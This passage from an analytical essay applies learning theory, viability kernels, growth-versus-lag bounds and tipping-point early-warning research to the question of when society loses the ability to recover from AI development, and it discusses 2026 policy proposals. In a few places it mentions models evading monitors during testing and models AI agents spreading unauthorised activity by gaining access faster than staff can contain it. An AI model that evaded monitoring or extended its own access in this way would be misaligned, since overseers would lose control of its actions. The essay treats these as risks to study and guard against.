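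The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called *No Heaven*, is that no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction and conclude that the agent is eventually either destroyed or permanently unable to reach any situation in which it could be. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer come to harm.

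The proof turns on the fact that such an agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a thousand times and never tries it again, although the opportunity keeps arising.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the 1,001st attempt and then pays maximal reward forever. This world is computable too, so the agent has to become optimal in it.
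3. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two worlds. If it is in the second, it keeps passing up maximal reward. By the No Heaven assumption its actual prospects stay below the maximum, so the gap never closes and the agent is not optimal there.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every course of action without end, including any that could destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

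The No Heaven assumption matters at step 3 because an agent that already received nearly maximal reward would lose nothing by ignoring the second world. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not be sure and might be missing something wonderful.

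Leike (2016) had already stated in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a dilemma whose wording he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent must enter every trap, in case one contains "hidden treasure". Once trapped, it can still count as optimal, because the definition compares it only with what is still possible from inside the trap.

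Leike also gives an example, taken from Hutter, in which no strategy does well in both of two possible worlds. In one world, action α leads to zero reward forever and action β to maximal reward forever. In the other, the two are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which world it is in, so either action gives it zero reward forever in one of them. Learning with small losses becomes possible if the environment is *recoverable*, by which Leike means that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and regain most of what it could have had. But this assumption rules out points of no return, since it implies that no mistake does lasting damage.

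An agent can also avoid the trap by giving up optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming. Trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the risky action gives no reward at step 100, the agent's probability that it never will rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring for good and will never find out if it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

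Cohen and colleagues propose their own agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it doesn't defer, it acts on its own best estimate. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a simulated grid where a fifth of the squares, on average, contained permanent traps, they paired Mentee with a mentor that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring on about 7% of steps.

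Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the rest of its behaviour is not guaranteed to be safe, since it may generalise badly and enter a trap while acting alone. This approach is harder to apply to the AI transition because no one has been through it before, but a mentor does not need to know where the edge is. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions merely because it is complicated and unfamiliar. A society could likewise treat its established practices as a mentor and depart from them only where it had good evidence, though it would then forgo any benefits for which it lacked such evidence.

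No one has proved that these theorems apply to a society. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about an agent that acts forever, cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and explores enough to become optimal in all of them. No society meets this description. People know a good deal about physics, economics and their own history, and they can choose not to pursue an opportunity. The theorem therefore does not show that AI development must end in catastrophe, or that the edge can't be found from indirect evidence. The reasoning does support a more modest conclusion about societies, that anyone who insists on testing every possibility that might be beneficial will also test the ones that can't be undone.

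### What safe learning requires

The successful methods differ in what they need and in what they deliver.

| Method | Needed at the outset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | A known safe control, a known way to reset, and a limit on how abruptly the dynamics vary | Every control tried meets the chosen safety level, with high confidence |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Existing data, a limit on irregularity, bounded noise, and states in which the machine can safely remain | Constraints hold at all times with a chosen probability |
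| Heim and colleagues | A rough initial estimate and restarts after failure | No guarantee until the estimate converges |
| Eisele and colleagues | Initial data and a definition of failure | At least 100 times fewer failures on two simulated tasks |
| Cohen and colleagues | A mentor who can be trusted to avoid the danger | Safe exploration and, eventually, at least the mentor's rewards |

Brogat-Motte and colleagues say that safe learning cannot begin without at least one control known to be safe. For AI development, the natural candidate is to hold capabilities at their present level. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that this is safe, because a spaceship can be intact even when it can no longer avoid a crash. Holding capabilities at this level must also be possible. A drone can hover on its own, but a halt to AI development would require many companies and governments to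 act together, and existing systems would keep spreading through the economy in the meantime. Safe learning therefore has a starting point only for those who believe that a halt is both achievable and stable.

When a system's behavior changes smoothly, an engineer can draw conclusions about an untested setting from a tested one nearby. Many quantities in AI development may change smoothly, but the guarantees also require a known limit on how fast they change. The two growth laws compared earlier are both smooth, yet they can look alike for a year before they separate. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest assuming an overly pessimistic limit when the true one is unknown, which preserves safety but slows exploration. For AI, a limit pessimistic enough to cover the faster law might permit hardly any progress. If Kasirzadeh is right that a weakened society can collapse suddenly at some threshold,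 the assumption of smoothness may itself be false.

The simulated vehicle and the running leg both have a signal that can be read before failure. The vehicle's experimenters know where the safe area ends and can see how close each run comes to leaving it, and the leg has a measure that shrinks as the edge approaches. The counterpart for AI would be the number of interventions that could still prevent a catastrophe, which is close to what Kokotajlo's definition of the point of no return describes. Nobody has an instrument that measures this number, and a substitute would help only if it declined gradually before the edge was reached.

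Heim and colleagues' program learns that a state is doomed only after it has led to a failure. If years pass between crossing the edge and the catastrophe, everything observed in those years will look like evidence that the state was safe.

**Resets and repetition.** Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method needs many independent runs from the same starting conditions. They mention that some systems can be reset only for a while, such as a batch chemical reactor, which operators can often reset early on but not after irreversible reactions have taken place. AI development is similar. A company can withdraw a model and restore an earlier one, but it cannot recall model weights that strangers have already downloaded, make its rivals forget a discovery, or quickly restore skills that people lost while relying on AI. Less can therefore be reset as development proceeds, and the transition as a whole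 happens only once.

### Repeating the experiment on a smaller scale

The best reply to all this is that individual AI systems are much easier to experiment on than societies. A developer can copy a system, run it a thousand times from the same starting point, provoke it into failing and delete the results. A failure inside such a test need not do any damage. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents similarly arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are reversible: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the child is on its own, it should know enough to judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to investigate.

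Whether lessons from small tests apply outside them depends on several conditions. Eisele and colleagues say the main one for their own method is that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the learned model matches that environment wherever the program treats the model as reliable. For AI systems, the tests would have to resemble real use closely, and developers would have to notice when real use moved beyond what they had tested.

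Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, trained several neural networks to predict the same machine's behaviour and used the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. They computed a set of states that stays safe for any error within a chosen multiple of that spread. The method worked on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot. But the guarantee does not hold if the real error is larger, and this is difficult to notice because networks trained on the same data can agree with one another and all be wrong.

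Tests of AI systems must meet conditions that tests of a pendulum do not. The system must behave in real use as it did in the test, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart. The test must contain the failures it provokes, and some AI test environments have turned out to be open to the internet. Results for one generation of models must also hold for the next, which again requires a known limit on how fast things change.

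Small tests also cover only dangers that arise on a small scale. Laboratory researchers can study whether a model evades its monitors, but they cannot reproduce the interaction of labour markets, power grids and governments on which Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway depends. Good tests could therefore help to locate the point at which developers lose control of a particular system while revealing little about when a society loses the ability to respond.

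Even an inaccurate small-scale model can be useful if researchers use it for estimates that are less sensitive to its errors. For the running leg, Heim and colleagues took some of the program's initial assumptions from a simulation whose spring was 20% too soft. They used the simulation only to estimate how quickly the safety measure varies from one state to another, and based the initial values on a way of running already known to work. They explain that errors in a simulation usually affect the values more than the rate of variation.

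The equivalent for AI would be to start from a system that people already control reliably and use small experiments to estimate how quickly control methods weaken as models become more capable. This works only if control weakens in roughly the same pattern in large systems as in small ones. If control drops abruptly at a capability level that no small experiment reaches, developers would have no data to predict the drop before a large system reached that level.

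## Can the edge be bounded without being located?

Someone who cannot compute the recoverable region may still be able to prove that certain states lie inside or outside it. An *inner bound* is a set of states wholly inside the region, so a system that stays in the set is safe. An *outer bound* is a set that contains the whole region, so a system that has left the set has crossed the edge. The edge lies between the two bounds.

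### Proving that a state is safe or doomed

One policy is enough to establish an inner bound. If some available policy can hold a system within a set of unfailed states forever, every state in that set is recoverable, even if better policies would save many more. In the continuous version of the hovering spaceship, the edge is at 0.56 with a maximum thrust of 0.5. A pilot who trusts the engines only up to 0.3 can still be sure that every position down to 0.27 is recoverable, because a thrust of 0.3 can hold the ship there. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues note that the recoverable region is the union of all sets within which some policy can hold the system, so two teams that have each proved a different set safe can combine them.

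An outer bound is harder to prove because it has to rule out every policy, but a shorter horizon makes this easier. After k passes, the deletion procedure described earlier leaves the states from which the system can avoid failure for at least k more steps. Every recoverable state is among them, so they form an outer bound, which each pass either tightens or leaves unchanged. If no available policy could get a society through the next ten years, it has already passed the edge. Finding a policy that works for ten years doesn't show that the society can still recover, since that policy may fail in the eleventh.

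### One strategy for every scenario

These proofs assume that the analyst knows the dynamics. Suppose instead that the constant part of the spaceship's gravity could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The edge is at 0.56 under the weakest gravity in that range and at 0.27 under the strongest. So whatever the true value, a ship that has not sunk past 0.27 can recover, and one that has sunk past 0.56 cannot. Between those points, whether the ship can recover depends on the true strength of gravity, which the pilot does not know.

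The general form of the inner bound is the *robust viability kernel*. The analyst chooses a set of scenarios to guard against, called the uncertainty set, and keeps only the states from which a single strategy avoids failure in all of them. A strategy here is a rule that selects an action based on the current state, so it can react to events as they happen, but it has to work without advance knowledge of the scenario.

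Being in the robust kernel is a stricter condition than having a remedy in each scenario. Leike takes from Hutter a pair of worlds in which the best action in each leads to permanent zero reward in the other. If permanent zero reward counts as failure, the starting state is recoverable in both worlds but still outside the robust kernel, because the agent must choose before it knows which world it is in.

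Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2018), in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, examined how much of a safe region survives this requirement. They modelled the 2013 outbreak of dengue, a virus that mosquitoes carry, in Cali, Colombia. The state consists of M, the infected share of mosquitoes, and H, the infected share of people, which change at the rates

M′ = aH(1 − M) − uM

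H′ = bM(1 − H) − 0.1H.

The rates at which the virus passes to mosquitoes and to people are a and b, and 0.1 corresponds to an infectious period of ten days. The city controls only u, the mosquitoes' death rate, which it can raise from 3.33% to 5% a day by spraying insecticide. The city fails if more than 0.001% of the population is infected at any time in a 60-day period.

Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara let a and b take a new value every day and compared three uncertainty sets:

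| Uncertainty set | a, per day | b, per day |
|---|---|---|
| None (values fitted to the outbreak) | 0.0766 | 0.0722 |
| Medium | 0 to 5 | 0 to 25 |
| Large | 0 to 10 | 0 to 50 |

Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara computed backwards from day 60 over a grid of 70 by 70 states. They kept a state only if some level of spraying led to another surviving state for every pair of values in the set. A large part of the region that was safe under the fitted values disappeared under the medium set, and more disappeared under the large one. The same happened when they raised the limit on infections tenfold. They plotted the three regions without giving their areas, but described the robust region as greatly reduced. An official who relied on the fitted values could start from a state that looked safe and still exceed the limit.

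Much of the loss comes from the ranges. The medium set comes from multiplying together the extremes of plausible ranges for biting, infection and mosquito numbers, and its highest value for b is about 350 times the fitted one. If both rates stayed at the top of that set, the equations imply that rare infections would multiply tens of thousands of times a day, and spraying would make almost no difference. The uncertainty set allows this on all sixty days. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara point out that the safe region is small partly because each day's values can vary independently of the day before, and they describe hedging against every risk as "totally risk averse".

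Guarding against a narrower set of uncertainties can reduce performance much less. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) computed a safe set for miniature race cars, guarding only against the rounding errors that a grid introduces. It treated the error as an opponent trying to push the car off the track. The cars drove more safely, and their lap times rose only slightly.

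### When the extremes are enough

Testing every strategy against every scenario quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Some systems allow a shortcut because a given change always pushes them in the same direction. De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez (2009), in *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models*, call such systems monotone. They consider fisheries where a larger stock this year always means at least as large a stock next year, and more fishing never increases next year's stock. The managers want to keep both the spawning stock and the annual catch above minimum levels forever.

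For an outer bound, De Lara and colleagues let the stock develop as if the boats fished as little as possible, but calculate each year's catch as if they fished as hard as possible. No real policy can do better on either count, so a stock that fails this test cannot be recovered. For an inner bound, they run the model once at constant minimum effort and once at constant maximum effort. Any stock that meets the requirements for both stock and catch in at least one run is recoverable. If the managers care only about preserving the fish, the run at minimum effort gives the exact region of recoverable stocks, because fishing harder can never help.

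The method works even for the Chilean sea bass, whose model tracks 36 age groups, far too many to compute on a grid. De Lara and colleagues calculated that no policy could sustain catches above 15,166 tons a year, and the boats landed more than that in 1992. For a second species, the alfonsino, the limit was 16,158 tons and landings stayed below it. Staying below the limit did not show that the alfonsino fishery was sustainable, because a system inside an outer bound may still be doomed.

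De Lara, Gajardo and Vicencio (2020), in *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders*, prove a general version for any suitable ranking of states, including rankings in which more of some quantities is worse. In their example, a city releases mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them worse at transmitting dengue, into an existing mosquito population. A ranking can treat more carriers as better and more of the other mosquitoes as worse.

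The Cali model is monotone too, because infections always rise with faster transmission and never rise with more spraying. The worst scenario therefore has both transmission rates at their maximum every day, and the best response is to spray as much as possible every day. Running the model once with those values shows whether a state belongs to the robust kernel.

The AI transition as a whole is probably not monotone. Greater capability worsens some dangers but may also help with safety research and defence against attacks, so a more capable state is not always worse. An analyst can still get a monotone problem by tracking one dangerous quantity and assuming only a limit on how fast it grows.

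### A bound from a doubling time and a lag

Suppose a quantity x causes a catastrophe when it reaches a level F. For example, x might be the length of the cyberattacks that AI systems can carry out unaided, or the number of copies of a system running outside anyone's control. Suppose also that x doubles at most once every d months, and that the *response lag*, the time from when a danger becomes measurable to when a correction takes effect, is m months.

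During the lag, x can grow by a factor of up to 2^(m/d). To be sure of keeping x below F, the response must therefore start while

x < F × 2^(−m/d).

With a lag of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, x can double three times before the correction takes effect, so the line is at one eighth of the failure level. With a doubling time of two months, x can double six times, and the line is at one sixty-fourth. The table gives the line as a percentage of F.

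| Doubling time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 months | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

If the assumptions hold, the states below the line form an inner bound. If x also doubles at least this fast, and nobody can shorten the lag, catastrophe is unavoidable from the states above the line, and the line is the edge. At the edge, x could still be 98% below the level that causes the catastrophe.

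The value of d must be the shortest average doubling time possible over the lag, which may be much shorter than today's. Suppose the lag is one year and x now doubles every four months, but its growth rate rises exponentially and is twice as high a year later. In that year x will double about 4.3 times and grow twentyfold. A response that started when x reached one eighth of F, based on today's pace, would come too late.

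The lag has to include the time needed to agree on a response, carry it out and enforce it. If evaluators measure x only every three months, waiting for the next measurement can add as much as three months to the lag. If their test can miss half of what a system can do, the line falls by another factor of two. The calculation also assumes that the correction stops the growth at once and for good, and that the catastrophe depends on x alone.

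Even if all this is true, the formula gives the line only as a fraction of F, which has to be estimated separately. If estimates of F differ by a factor of 1,000, so do the resulting lines. That is about ten doublings, which take 40 months if the doubling time is four months and 20 months if it is two. Faster growth makes the date of the edge less sensitive to F, but it also leaves less time to respond.

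Accelerating growth can set a deadline even without an estimate of the failure level, F. Under the earlier feedback law with k = +0.1, capability becomes infinite in year ten, so anyone who needs a year to respond would have to start by year nine, however high F is. This deadline is only as accurate as the feedback law is in the last years before year ten.

### Slower growth or a faster response

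The position of the line depends only on m/d, the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, so doubling the doubling time raises the line as much as halving the lag. But the two changes leave different amounts of time to start a response. Suppose x is ten doublings below F, it doubles every two months, and the lag is 12 months. It will reach F in 20 months, which leaves 8 months to start a response. Halving the lag extends this to 14 months. Doubling the doubling time extends it to 28 months, because it also delays the date at which x reaches F.

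*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress. The act would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. The limits could also apply to the inputs to development. If developers obeyed them and CAISI could measure capability reliably, the law would provide the minimum doubling time that the calculation needs. Limits on an input such as computing power might be easier to check, but they would not stop growth from better algorithms.

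According to Hashim and colleagues, the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, a quantity that doubled every four months would grow about 23-fold, and one that doubled every two months, 512-fold. Growth might therefore cross the line before the limit meant to prevent that takes effect.

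In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different limit on growth. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a more advanced one. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which restrains the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

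A waiting period limits how many generations of models can build on one another in a year. A 90-day wait allows about four, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. If nothing else drove growth and each generation at most doubled x, a 90-day wait would keep the doubling time to at least about three months. If each generation could multiply x by ten, x could grow 10,000-fold in a year under the same wait. Human researchers and older models could also keep making improvements during the wait.

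The formula leaves out a benefit of slowing down that Amodei describes. In a September 2026 essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Better alignment could raise F, because a catastrophe would then require a more capable system. It could also make a correction more likely to work.

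Other proposals would shorten the lag. The AI Kill Switch Act, one of several bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. This would speed up the last step of a response, but it would not help anyone notice the danger or decide to act.

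A draft bill from Anthropic covers the earlier steps. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The 72 hours may be a small part of the lag, which also includes the assessment and the court proceedings.

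The requirement that the risk be imminent matters more. Suppose x doubles every two months. If the whole process took two weeks and suspending one model solved the problem, the response could safely wait until x reached 85% of F. But if the solution required new safeguards across the industry and took a year, the response would have to start when x was one sixty-fourth of F, and it would then be hard to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

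### Stopping well short of an unknown threshold

A cap on capability is a claimed inner bound. Its supporters believe the states below it are safe and some available policy can keep AI development there. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence". According to WLRN, their definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance and systems capable of dominating humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The second description puts the cap at the failure level, which leaves no room for a lag, so regulators would have to predict what a system will be able to do before a developer finishes building it.

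OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human abilities grow, so they provide an inner bound only if that confidence is justified. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The proposal suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but it does not specify where any threshold should be.

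Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose any attempt to build superintelligence with present methods, would set the limit much earlier. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity must act without waiting for certainty, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. It compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog. AI development might get out of control once AI systems can automate all AI research, and this could happen quietly inside a laboratory.

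Its main example is the brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but otherwise very similar, with no extra component that makes humans intelligent. An observer who saw only the brains could not easily have told which size would lead to a species that walked on the Moon. The example shows that a smooth change can have abrupt consequences. But someone who could test the animals' behaviour at every size, as developers can test their models, might have been able to detect the threshold.

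The argument does not establish an inner bound. Not knowing where the edge lies is a good reason to avoid moving towards it, but it does not show that the present state is on the safe side. If thresholds cannot be recognised in advance, the last one may already have passed. It is conceivable that existing models will lead to catastrophe whatever people do, and adding this scenario to the uncertainty set removes the present state from the robust kernel. A bound that covers all conceivable dynamics therefore leaves no safe set.

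Stopping can also fail. Common Dreams quotes Amodei's view that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI. Suppose the uncertainty set includes one world where a halt lets such a state take permanent control, and another where continuing leads to a loss of control over AI. If nobody can tell the two apart before choosing, then, as in Leike's case, each world has a remedy but no single strategy works in both.

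The robust kernel cannot settle this disagreement, because the choice of scenarios is one of its inputs. Supporters of a halt could reply that they need to consider only plausible scenarios, and that continuing leads to disaster in more of these than stopping does. This may well be right, but it is no longer a guarantee, because it depends on a judgement about probabilities.

Bounds can still help compare states when none is safe in every scenario. A spaceship at 0.2 can hold its position if the constant part of gravity is at most 0.35, while one at 0.4 can do so only up to 0.21. The ship at 0.2 is therefore safe under a wider range of gravities.

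The same comparison works for AI. A response that starts before x reaches one sixty-fourth of the failure level takes effect in time with a 12-month lag and a two-month doubling time, or with a 24-month lag and a four-month doubling time. If it starts only at one eighth, it is too late in both cases. Starting earlier therefore protects against faster growth and slower institutions, but it gives up whatever benefits the extra capability would have brought.

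## Would warning signs appear before the edge?

The bound based on a doubling time and a lag needs an estimate of the level at which catastrophe occurs, and there may be no good one. However, a system near certain tipping points recovers more and more slowly from small shocks, an effect known as *critical slowing down*. An observer who measures the recovery might get a warning without knowing that level or the system's dynamics. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signals in forests, ice sheets and ocean currents, with mixed results.

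### How slowing down becomes visible

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the standard one-variable model. Let y be a system's distance from its resting state. It changes according to

dy = −c y dt + σ dW,

where c is the recovery rate and the last term stands for random shocks of strength σ. If no further shock arrives, a displacement shrinks by a factor of e^(−c) in one unit of time. The same factor is the *autocorrelation at lag one*, the correlation between one measurement and the next, taken one unit of time later. The variance of y is σ²/(2c), because shocks that fade slowly pile up.

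| Recovery rate c | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation at lag one | Variance, relative to c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.78 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 10 |

Most of the change in recovery rate and variance comes late. In the type of tipping point that researchers most often assume, a stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish. As the system approaches that point, its recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. Three quarters of the way there, the recovery rate has only halved and the variance has only doubled. By the time the variance has risen tenfold, the system has covered 99% of the distance.

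At other types of tipping point, c falls in proportion to the distance itself, which changes the estimated date of the event. Suppose c falls from 1 to 0.8 in a year and the forcing continues at the same pace. The tipping point is then 1.8 years away under the square-root law and four years away under the proportional law.

A tipping point is the level of some outside pressure at which a system's resting state disappears, and a system held at that level will tip. The edge of the recoverable region also depends on how quickly people can reverse the pressure. If they can reverse it quickly, they may still save a system that has passed its tipping point, but if they can only reverse it slowly, the edge comes before the tipping point.

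### Three ways to tip

*Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2018) distinguishes three causes of tipping. If the system is like a ball resting in a bowl, *bifurcation-induced* tipping happens when the bowl slowly flattens until it no longer holds the ball. As the bowl flattens, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push. This critical slowing down can precede the tipping if the change is slow and the pushes are small.

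In *noise-induced* tipping, the bowl keeps its shape, and an unlucky run of pushes knocks the ball over the rim. The recovery rate need not change beforehand. In *rate-induced* tipping, the bowl also keeps its shape but slides sideways too fast for the ball to keep up. The equilibrium stays stable, so there is no general reason to expect a warning signal. However, Ritchie and Sieber note that in one standard model of rate-induced tipping, variance and autocorrelation do rise before the system comes closest to its critical speed.

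All three are conceivable for AI. Capability could reach a level at which oversight fails, however slowly it got there. Several incidents at once could overwhelm safeguards that could have handled each one alone. Or institutions might fail because capability rises faster than they can adapt, even if they could adapt to any given level with enough time. In the last two cases, recovery from small incidents might look normal until shortly before the point of no return.

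### How the signals fail

Much of the evidence for early warning signals comes from systems known to have collapsed. Researchers take a climate or lake record that ended in a sudden change and look for rising variance before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this selection biases the test. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that someone who matches it is innocent.

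Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching and any collapse was due to chance. The population collapsed in 266 of 1,000 runs. When they examined only those 266, using the data just before each collapse, they found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the runs as a whole. To cross the threshold by chance, a population has to take many steps in the same direction in quick succession, which looks like slow recovery.

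These were not successful warnings, even though each population did collapse. When the alarm would have sounded, collapse was still unlikely because the population tended strongly to return to its usual size. A stricter method, which fitted a model of an approaching tipping point, found no sign of one in any of the 266 cases.

An experiment that includes survivors avoids the bias. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used data from ten honey-bee hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

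Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The two standard signals did no better than chance, and the simple fall in temperature did only slightly better. These scores are rough because ten hives give just 25 pairs to compare, but the study's simulations support the same conclusion. Simulated colonies do slow down before they collapse, but the signal became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and a one-year record never gave a lasting signal. Temperature was also a poor proxy, since in some hives it stayed steady while the colony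 shrank.

Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, published in September, raises a more basic difficulty. The signals assume that a system stays close to its resting state while conditions change. When conditions change quickly the system lags behind, and the signal lags with it. Lohmann simulated the equation

dx = −(x² + μ) dt + σ dW,

raising μ steadily from −1 to 1 over 15 units of time. The stable state disappears at μ = 0, halfway through. Across 10,000 runs, the steep rise in variance came only after that, just before the state x fell below zero. An observer with a single run would see much less, because separating the fluctuations from the underlying trend removes part of the signal.

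Whether such a warning comes too late depends on the available interventions. In the equation without noise, x reaches zero about two units of time after the stable state disappears. Freezing μ at that moment would not help, because there is no longer a stable state to return to. Resetting μ to −1 would still work until about 3.7 units after the threshold. But if the reset took five units to arrange, it would have to begin 1.3 units before the threshold, before the steep rise started. The corresponding choice in AI is between halting development and rolling it back, and a halt after the tipping point would fail in the same way.

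Lohmann also describes a "catch-22". The signals are attractive because they need no detailed model, but without one an observer can't tell whether rising variance comes from critical slowing down, or whether the coming change will be large or small. Observers also can't check the method against earlier cases when the event has never happened before, as with human-caused climate tipping and the AI transition.

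Warnings become weaker still when one system drives another. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) simulated a slow system whose tipping pushes a system 20 times faster towards its own tipping point. Even for the slow system alone, forecasts quickly lost accuracy as the horizon lengthened. When the push came only while the slow system was tipping, forecasts for the fast system made before then were no better than random guesses. If automated AI research took off and overwhelmed people's control of AI systems already in use, measurements of that control might similarly give no warning until the take-off had begun.

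### Better alarms and how to score them

Some of these faults can be reduced. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) proposes a method called TIPMOC, which fits the variance with both a straight line and a curve that climbs towards infinity at some future point. It raises an alarm only when the curve has fitted much better than the line three times in a row, so rising variance alone is not enough.

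In simulations of five systems that tip, including versions with irregular measurements and correlated shocks, TIPMOC detected the approaching tipping point in 93% to 100% of runs. It gave no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems that do not tip. In one of those two, only the shocks grew stronger, yet a common measure of upward trend was higher on average for it than for any of the systems that tip.

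TIPMOC was less good at locating the tipping point. Between 21% and 91% of its estimates fell within a tolerance band around the true value, depending on the system, and early alarms tended to place the tipping point too close. All the tests were simulations in which the system had time to settle at each new level of pressure before Masuda measured it. Lohmann's objection concerns systems that don't have time to settle.

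Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast needs a fixed horizon before anyone can score it, because a prediction that tipping will happen at some unspecified date can never be proved wrong. With a horizon, a forecast can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* predicts tipping that does not happen within the horizon, and a *missed alarm* fails to predict tipping that does. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces missed alarms but produces more false ones, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

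Even a good alarm can give mostly false warnings if the event is rare. Suppose an alarm sounds before 90% of crossings and in 5% of years without a crossing, and that the chance of a crossing in any year is 2%. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a crossing is only 27%, which might still be reason enough to act if the loss were large. When it doesn't sound, the chance falls to 0.2%, so under these assumptions silence is informative too.

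But someone has to know the 90% and the 5%. A weather service can estimate them from thousands of storms and quiet days. For the AI transition, the estimates could come only from simulations, which would require dynamics that are unknown.

### What would a recovery rate for AI be?

The model fits the control of AI systems better than it fits AI capability, which has no resting state to return to. Let y be the amount of unauthorised activity by AI agents, which is normally close to zero. An incident raises y, and staff lower it again by detecting the activity, containing it and reversing its effects. The time this takes corresponds to recovery time in the model.

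A simple model shows why that time might lengthen before control fails. Suppose staff remove unauthorised activity at a rate h, while the agents extend it at a rate g by gaining new access. The recovery rate is then c = h − g, and control fails when g reaches h. Let h be 1 per day and let g double every four months:

| Month | Rate of spread g | Days to remove half the activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
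| 4 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

Someone who reviewed the figures every four months would see a small increase at month 4 and an alarming one at month 8, about 18 days before the agents pull ahead of the staff.

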